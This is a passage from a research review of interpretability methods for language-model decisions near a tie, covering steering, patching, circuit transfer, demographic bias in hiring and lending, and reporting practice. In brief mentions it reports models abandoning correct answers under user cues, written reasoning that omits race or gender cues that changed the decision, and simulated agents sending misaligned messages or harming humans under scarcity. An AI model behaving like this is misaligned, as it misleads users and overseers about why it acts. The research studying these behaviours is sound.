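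Karvonen and Marks computed one direction for race and one for gender from the differences in average activations between groups in a separate, synthetic dataset. At every layer and token, they moved the activation to the midpoint between the two groups on each direction:

edited activation = activation − (projection − midpoint) × direction

When they edited both attributes, they summed the two corrections. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5.

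This is strong evidence that the gaps depended on information carried by these directions. The edit covered the whole network, so a later layer could not restore the signal along the same direction. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni group of one of two historically Black or two predominantly white colleges. The directions came from other kinds of clues, so the edit must have removed more than the models' response to particular names.

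General damage is a less likely explanation. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

The experiment doesn't identify the layer or component that turns the information into a decision. Editing everywhere also removes anything else that lies along the two directions, including information unrelated to race or gender. Giving one group's résumés the other group's natural values along these directions would test whether the directions are sufficient to produce the gap.

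A model's own explanation of its choice can't replace these tests. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés where changing the race or gender signal flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### Steerable decisions without a gap to explain

Steering can also reveal an influence where ordinary decisions show no bias. In the preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or white. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names, and its decisions differed within only 22 pairs.

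The average activations still differed between the two groups. Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of this difference to the model's activations on 32 approved applications with white names, moving them towards the average for Black names. In some middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all the approvals into denials.

An edit this large is little evidence of how the model makes ordinary decisions. The difference was about 1% of the activation's size, so an edit of 40 times the difference was about 40% of it. Natural applications may never vary that much along this direction. There was also almost no gap in approvals, so the direction had little to explain.

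Equal approval rates don't prove that the model ignores race. One component could raise an applicant's chance of approval because of the name while another lowers it. To test this, a researcher could swap a component's natural values between the two applications in each pair and record how the margin changes, even when the decision stays the same.

Two of the draft's other results have a similar problem with the size of the edit. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, and Tripathy and Buckmann take this as evidence that race matters and not just the change of name. But those differences were also much smaller, so the same multiplier made a smaller edit. In the other result, the researchers flipped all 32 approvals by adding a difference from a late layer to layer 24, multiplied by only ten. That difference was much longer than layer 24's own, so the smaller multiplier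 did not necessarily mean a smaller edit. Comparing vectors of equal length would help in both cases.

Tripathy and Buckmann also report that steering worked much better on approved applicants with white names, whom they steered towards the Black average, than on denied applicants with Black names, whom they steered towards the white average. Denials rarely became approvals, whichever group they steered towards. Since the model denied almost three quarters of applications, the denied applicants may have started further from the threshold. Measuring the change in the margin would show whether steering had a weaker effect on them.

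The researchers also had another model search for instructions that would produce a racial gap. Under the most effective instruction, which was to judge applicants partly by their names, Gemma approved 37.6% of the white-name applications and 10.0% of the Black-name ones. The model can therefore use this information when the instructions make names relevant, which is a practical risk. This result doesn't show that the model used names under the original instructions.

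### When steering and natural differences disagree

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) give a case where steering is misleading. They computed an expertise direction by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences from a novice, then used it to steer decisions about candidates for an IT job.

In Llama-3-8B, steering towards expertise raised the hiring rate from 95.3% to 98.9%, and steering away from it lowered the rate to 41.2%. Yet rejected candidates often scored higher on the expertise direction than accepted ones, the opposite of what we would expect if natural differences in expertise affected decisions in the same way. The model rejected fewer than one candidate in twenty, so the evidence is limited, but it shows why a researcher should compare the steering effect with the natural pattern.

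In the two Gemma models, accepted candidates scored higher. A candidate's race and gender also shifted the score, yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. The shifts may have been too small to change many decisions, or other influences may have cancelled them out. The study therefore shows that demographic information reaches a direction that can affect hiring, but not that it affects hiring through that direction.

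### When removing a direction increases the difference

Making two activations more alike does not always make the outputs more alike. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues asked models for ten recommendations based on a user's history, once with the user described as a woman and once as a man. They measured how much the two lists differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), and how far apart the model's activations were for the two prompts.

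Lu and colleagues then removed a gender direction from the five layers most sensitive to gender. For film recommendations by Qwen3-32B, the distance between activations fell to about an eighth of its original value, but the difference between the lists rose from 0.359 to 0.764. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference rose from 0.400 to 0.499 for films and from 0.381 to 0.588 for books. These three results are measurements, but the figures they list for three other conditions with the same pattern are estimates, so they are not independent evidence.

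The result shows that the amount of gender information along a direction is a poor measure of how much that direction affects the output. Other parts of the activation can still carry the information, and the edit may make the model more sensitive to them. The edit may also disturb the model in ways unrelated to gender. The model makes many token choices in sequence to write each list, so one flip at a near-tie can change everything after it.

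This is compatible with Karvonen and Marks because the two studies measure different things. A gap in interview rates is an average of signed differences, so random changes favoring either group tend to cancel out. The difference between two lists is never negative, so random changes add to it. An edit could therefore remove a consistent advantage for one group while making individual outputs less stable.

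For a close choice, the researcher should report both the average signed change in the margin and the average magnitude of that change. If removing the direction brings the signed difference between groups close to zero but leaves large differences within individual pairs, the model may have been using the direction for the consistent part of the preference, while something else determines the individual choices.

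## When the features found hold beyond the constructed pairs

A feature that moves the decision margin on near-tied pairs may have no effect on clearer choices, new wordings or new options. The finding may also not hold in another answer format, in another model or in ordinary use. These failures have different causes, so a researcher has to test for each separately.

The first test beyond the constructed pairs should use clearer choices, because a search that uses only near-tied pairs can't show whether a feature affects every choice or only the close ones.

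### Push, scaling or gate

A constant push adds the same number of nats to an option's margin however clear the choice is, so it is always present but changes the answer only when the options are nearly tied. Suppose a component adds 0.2 nat to the margin of the option listed first. A margin of −0.1 becomes 0.1 and the answer flips, but a margin of −4 becomes −3.8 and the answer stays the same. The order effect in the decision model Laya fits this description, since reordering the options changed its answer far more often on the questions where it was least confident.

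Scaling a model's confidence multiplies the margin instead of adding to it. Doubling turns a margin of 0.2 into 0.4 and one of −3 into −6. The leading option stays ahead, so greedy decoding gives the same answer, but sampled answers become more consistent. The final rescaling of the residual stream can also change confidence. If a neuron adds a long vector in a direction that hardly affects any logit, the rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream, and the differences between logits shrink too. GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and several other open models have such neurons.

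A gated feature moves the margin only near a tie, so only gated features are tie-breakers in the strict sense. Either the feature becomes active only on close choices, or later components respond to it only then.

A constant push and a gated feature look the same on near-tied pairs. On clearer pairs, their effects have to be compared in log-odds (in nats) rather than probability, because even a constant push barely changes the probability there and would look gated.

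### Fitting a line to the margins

The researcher needs pairs that range from clear wins for option A, through near-ties, to clear losses. The choice between a car and a sum of money works well because raising the sum in steps changes the margin while the rest of the prompt stays the same. Option A should be the option with the property the feature tracks, such as the gift that needs water, rather than the option the model prefers. If option A were always the preferred option, all the baseline margins would be positive, and a push towards the property would raise the margin in some pairs and lower it in others.

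The researcher then raises the feature by the same natural-sized amount in every prompt and fits a straight line:

patched margin = α + β × baseline margin

The intercept α is the push in nats, and the slope β is the scaling factor. These invented margins show what each kind of influence would produce:

| Baseline margin | Constant push of 0.5 | Scaling by one half | Push of 0.5 only near ties |
|---|---|---|---|
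| −4 | −3.5 | −2 | −4 |
| −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Fitted α | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fitted β | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The gated push and a constant push of 0.1 nat give the same line, so the researcher should also plot the effect (the patched margin minus the baseline margin) against the baseline margin. In that plot, a gated push appears as a hump around zero.

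Another plot should show the feature's activation in unpatched runs against the distance from the tie. Raising the feature by hand bypasses any gate that normally keeps it inactive, so a feature that is normally active only on close choices could move every margin equally, as if it were always active. Only the unpatched runs would show the gate. If the activation rises near ties but raising the feature moves no margin, the feature tracks closeness without affecting the choice.

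In the number study, nearly identical edits lowered the margin by similar amounts on the near-tied prompt and on a new wording that was far from a tie. We would expect this if the edit shifted the margin by a constant amount, but two prompts are too few to fit a line.

Noise in the baseline margin can make a push look like scaling. Suppose the true margins have a standard deviation of 0.3 nat and each measurement has an independent error of 0.2. For a pure push, the expected slope is

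0.3² / (0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.69

which looks like a large loss of confidence. If the true margins have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the slope is 0.996, so a wide range of margins largely removes the problem. It also helps to measure the baseline twice. The researcher sorts the pairs into groups by the first measurement, averages the second measurement and the patched margin within each group, and fits the line to those averages.

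With labelled slots, the researcher should fit the content margin and the slot bias separately, because a component that scales only one of them can flip the answer, even though scaling the total margin cannot. For example, if the content margin is −0.5 and the slot bias is 0.7, the total margin is 0.2. Doubling only the content margin changes the total to −0.3, which flips the answer.

A gate may also respond to conflict rather than closeness. Some pairs tie because neither option has much in its favor, and others because strong reasons on each side cancel out. A test set with both kinds can show whether closeness or conflict activates the gate.

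### A direction for confidence

The best evidence for an internal direction of this kind in two-option choices is *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* (2026). The researchers gave a range of open models a choice between two options with no correct answer, and instructed them to be as certain or as uncertain as possible. They tracked certainty by the entropy of the output, which for two options is

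entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 0.69 nats, when the two options tie. It falls to 0.58 at a margin of 1 nat and 0.19 at a margin of 3. Several models raised or lowered their entropy when instructed to, and more explicit prompts worked better. By contrasting activations, the researchers found a linear direction that the models use under such instructions. Steering along it changed the entropy even without the instruction.

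A fall in entropy alone does not show that the direction scales the margin, because entropy does not depend on which option is ahead. Adding a constant that takes the margin from 0.2 to 2.2 would also lower entropy. The signed margins would distinguish the two explanations, since scaling up should move pairs on both sides of the tie away from zero, while adding a constant should move them all the same way. Even if the direction scales the margin, that would explain how consistently a model names its favored option, not why it favors that option.

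The idea has a precedent in work on agents, which are models that take a series of actions. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn and colleagues (2024) built a steering vector by weighting activations by entropy. Adding the vector made an agent's actions more varied and changed the uncertainty it expressed. Adjusting how tokens were sampled had not been enough to make the agent explore.

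Confidence can also be the wrong thing to intervene on. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied cues such as "I think the answer is B", which lead models to abandon a correct answer. They measured confidence as the correct answer's margin over its closest rival when the cue was absent. As a predictor of which answers would flip, this margin scored 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. We would expect roughly this result if cues reduce the margin and the closest choices flip first.

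Yet steering towards higher confidence did not reliably prevent flips. In 13 settings where steering changed confidence and kept accuracy high, it had no consistent effect on flips. This may be because the direction scales the cue's contribution along with everything else, and multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign.

### Crossing closeness with scarcity

The same logic applies to a property of the situation, such as scarcity. Suppose a researcher suspects that a scarcity feature breaks ties in favor of whichever option is running out. The prompt states that either few or many kayaks remain, and says nothing about the supply of the alternative. The researcher crosses this with a near-tied pair and a clear pair. The margins below are invented:

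| Pair | Ample kayaks | Scarce kayaks | Effect of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tied: kayak or parrot | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Clear: kayak or broken umbrella | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = (0.6 − 0.1) − (4.1 − 4.0) = 0.4 nat

The interaction of 0.4 suggests a gate rather than a constant push, which would give zero, but it doesn't establish one. A push of 0.5 nat combined with scaling by 0.9 gives almost the same table, because 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 is 0.59 and 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.0 is 4.1. To distinguish the two, the researcher needs a third pair, in which the kayak clearly loses. If its margin there is −4.0 with ample supply, scarcity should barely change it if there is a gate, but should raise it to −3.1 if there is a push combined with scaling.

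Next, the researcher copies the feature's value from each scarce prompt into the matching ample prompt. If the feature carries the effect, these patches should reproduce the 0.5 and 0.1 nat effects. Copying the value from the scarce near-tied prompt into the clear one then helps locate the gate. If the clear margin rises by 0.5 nat, the gate controls whether the feature becomes active. If it rises by only 0.1 nat, later components probably gate the feature's effect.

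"Few" and "many" may have effects unrelated to supply, so a control should put the same two words in an irrelevant sentence, for example about clouds. Another version should make the parrot scarce instead of the kayak. Estimating the interaction also requires many pairs, because it combines four measurements. If each has an independent error of 0.05 nat, the interaction has an error of 0.1 nat.

No published study seems to have traced the effect of scarcity through a model's activations, and the existing work concerns behaviour. The closest in design is *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?* (2026), which varies the scarcity of hospital beds and uses matched pairs of patients who differ in a medically irrelevant attribute. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compares scarce, moderate and abundant resources in a simulation where agents can share, cooperate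 or harm humans.

The few available results don't point to one simple effect. *The Energy Society* (2026) simulates agents that earn energy by doing jobs. The researchers cut the jobs available per round from 12 to 6 and expected all the agents to struggle, but two became more efficient in the cooperative setting, partly because they chose different jobs.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that agents with low stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message. With the combined labels of three judges, the estimate fell to 1.10 and its interval included no effect. Low stock also arose during the simulation rather than being randomly assigned, so whatever caused it may have affected the messages too.

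### New wordings and new options

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found failures of both kinds. The study repeated earlier experiments on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can continue with the false answer from the prompt, "Google", or the true one, "Apple". The original study had traced the outcome to a few attention heads, and Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced its main findings in the same two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

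Replacing the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:") markedly lowered the logit of the false answer. The original wording had let the model copy the end of a sentence it had just read, so part of the effect came from the repetition.

In their other test, they sorted the prompts by subject. Vehicles and computers made up more than half of the original dataset, and the published intervention on the heads was ineffective for subjects with few prompts. An average over the whole dataset would hide this, so researchers should report effects for each group of options separately.

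It's better to divide the options before building pairs, so that the search pairs and the held-out test pairs have none in common. If the search includes a kayak against a parrot and the test includes a kayak against a horse, a feature that only responds to kayaks will pass. Results can also fail to hold when the model plays a different character. The preference probe in Gemma worked on topics left out of its training but failed when the model played a sadist.

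### Different circuits or the same mechanism

When a finding does not carry over, the model may be using a different mechanism on the new inputs. Researchers often investigate this by comparing circuits. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour. Its faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when researchers ablate everything outside it:

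faithfulness = (circuit's margin − ablated margin) / (full model's margin − ablated margin)

The ablated margin is what remains when the whole circuit is ablated too. A score of 1 means the circuit alone gives the full margin, and 0 means it does no better than the ablated model. This score is also normalised, so it is unreliable when the full and ablated margins are close.

A high score does not show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extracted a single circuit from an equal mix of two tasks, addition and recalling which object a prompt had placed in a given box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits extracted from each task separately scored 0.92 on addition and 0.60 on the boxes, but the addition circuit scored −0.17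 on the boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had evidently combined two sets of connections.

Rai and colleagues then asked whether examples of a single task share a mechanism. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter, and extracted a circuit from each. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

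Some of the drops were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit from prompts about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. But any shortfall larger than the noise in the test sets counted as a failure, so the 86 one-way pairs may include much smaller drops. The noise estimate came from resampling the test prompts and did not include variation from extracting the circuit again.

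*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this variation can be considerable. The models had to copy a sequence, for example by continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They tested five Pythia models under five conditions (four bands of token frequency and a mixed control) and extracted three circuits for each combination, 75 in total.

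Much of the circuits' apparent specialisation by band was variation between extractions. Circuits from different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their combined connections, depending on the model, and repeated extractions from the same band shared only slightly more, between 39% and 80%.

The circuits from different bands worked almost interchangeably. Makou and colleagues took the connections found in only one band and added them to the core shared by all five conditions. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the connections came from. The researchers also replaced the activation at the last position with one from an example in a different band. In the four larger models, the output matched the answer for that example at least 94% of the time, and activations from the same band did no better.

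A positive control makes this negative result more convincing. Makou and colleagues trained small models in which one token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The same procedure detected the difference in all six, as components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

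The two studies are compatible. Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the prompts, which may well require different computations, while Makou and colleagues changed only the tokens within a fixed structure. Rai and colleagues also found that all nine pairs of variants of sequence completion, a task close to the copying task, transferred in both directions.

Makou and colleagues' circuits also did not always transfer equally well in both directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from common tokens were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones, compared with 92.1% in the opposite direction. The circuits from rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-token circuits. Some of the 86 one-way pairs may likewise involve a circuit that lacks a few necessary connections rather than a different mechanism.

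Overlap is a poor guide to transfer in both studies. In Rai and colleagues' pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when circuits transferred both ways and 0.55 when they transferred one way, and it fell only to 0.45 when neither transferred. Comparing two shortlists of features would be no better a test, because a model may have several ways to produce the same output, and a search may find different ones on different samples. A better test is to take the features found on one set of pairs, intervene on them in another set and measure the change in the margin.

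Neither study selected near-tied inputs. Makou and colleagues could reliably detect accuracy differences only of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and a shift too small to change accuracy could still decide a near-tied choice.

If the search set may contain several mechanisms, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by attribution pattern before extracting anything. This largely separated the variants in all seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently more informative than a random split, so the groups are only hypotheses to test by intervention.

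### One mechanism for several cues

Conversely, one mechanism may underlie influences that look different. Gupta and colleagues tested this with four kinds of cue towards a wrong option: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, and an earlier example with the wrong label.

The researchers ranked attention heads by how many flips each one reversed when they replaced its output with its output from the prompt without the cue. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching the top eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of held-out flips, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. When the researchers left one kind of cue out of the search in two of the models, patching the selected heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the flips that cue caused. In a larger Qwen model, the effect was spread over more heads.

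These patches were at the last token, so the heads may carry only the answer letter, as in the gift example. If so, all four kinds of cue would appear to share a mechanism because every answer passes through the same late step. Patching from a prompt that lacks the cue and lists the options in a different order would test this.

Other evidence comes from earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues compared two successive versions of a model, from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and gave each version the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For suggested answers, this moved each version's response to the cue 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. For two kinds of cue left out of the earlier tests, it moved the response 48% to 78% of the way wherever the two versions' responses differed. Different kinds of cue therefore seem to share the mechanism to some extent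 before the model produces its letter.

How much the heads matter also seems to depend on the task. They played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers. But when the user challenged a correct answer, patching them reversed 75% of the retractions in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama. Finding these heads in multiple-choice tests therefore doesn't show that they govern agreement with users in general.

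### Other formats, other models and ordinary use

A feature that pushes towards the letter "A" will fail when the model has to answer with a digit or the option's name. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this. It fixes the steering direction, layer, position and strength before testing any new answer format, and compares the result with random vectors of the same length. Choosing a new strength for every format would make transfer look better than it is.

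The format can change which model seems more biased. Gupta and colleagues counted flips only among questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. Four of the six base models they studied rarely answered correctly in the chat format, so few of their answers could flip. In this format, later training appeared to make four models more susceptible to the cue. In plain text, which both the base and later-trained versions could process, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four.

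The researcher has to repeat the search for a separately trained model, because neuron 8172 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 8172 in another. The role of a single attention head in one model may be spread over several in another. When Dotsinski and colleagues moved from GPT-2 and Pythia to Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the heads were much less specialised. One head contributed strongly to the false answer, but support for the true one was spread over several.

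Ordinary use differs from an experiment in what people ask and in how obvious the comparison is. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how 14 models distribute money between people in need, varies the task, the comparison and the presentation. When the comparison is obvious, models may split the money equally, which can hide demographic disparities that appear under more realistic prompts. The way a claim explained the need for money had an effect several times the size of the demographic disparities and, unlike those disparities, it stayed stable across tasks and presentations.

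How much a constant effect matters in practice depends on how many ordinary choices are close. If a feature adds 0.2 nat to an option, it decides only the choices where that option leads by less than 0.2 nat. Suppose a log of real requests contains 10,000 choices, and 150 have such a margin. The feature then decides 1.5% of the choices in the log, even if it decides most of the constructed pairs. Measuring the margins in such a log takes much less compute than patching and should come before any claim about how often a feature decides what users see.

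### What to report

Readers can see many of these failures only if the report says which inputs the researcher kept. Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small completed 5,179 of the original study's 10,000 prompts correctly without the false statement, though the study claimed to use only such prompts. In the number study, a report that left out the eleven new wordings that failed the entry rules would have made the test look far broader than it was.

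A report on a feature behind close choices should therefore include:

1. Held-out pairs. State how many pairs, options and wordings the search used, and how many new ones the test used. Fix the feature, layer, position and size of the edit before the test, and give the results for each kind of change separately.
2. A range of margins. Include clear choices in both directions as well as near-ties. Give the fitted intercept and slope with their uncertainty, and plot the effect in nats and the natural activation against the baseline margin.
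3. Controls. Compare the effect with natural activations from unrelated prompts and with edits of equal length to other features. Reverse the order of the options and use at least one other set of labels. If the report claims that a feature does not transfer, include a case where the same test detects a real difference.
4. Eligibility rules. State the cutoff for a near-tie, the answer formats that count and the reasons for excluding a prompt. Give the number of prompts left after each rule, and keep every eligible pair in the average whether or not it flipped.

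A report should include the criteria set in advance even when the results don't meet them. Gupta and colleagues required their six middle layers to have more than twice the effect of the strongest random set of layers. The layers missed this threshold in one model because some random sets included a layer with an important head. They reported the miss and tested twenty new random sets that excluded that layer, all of which fell below their limit for transfer.
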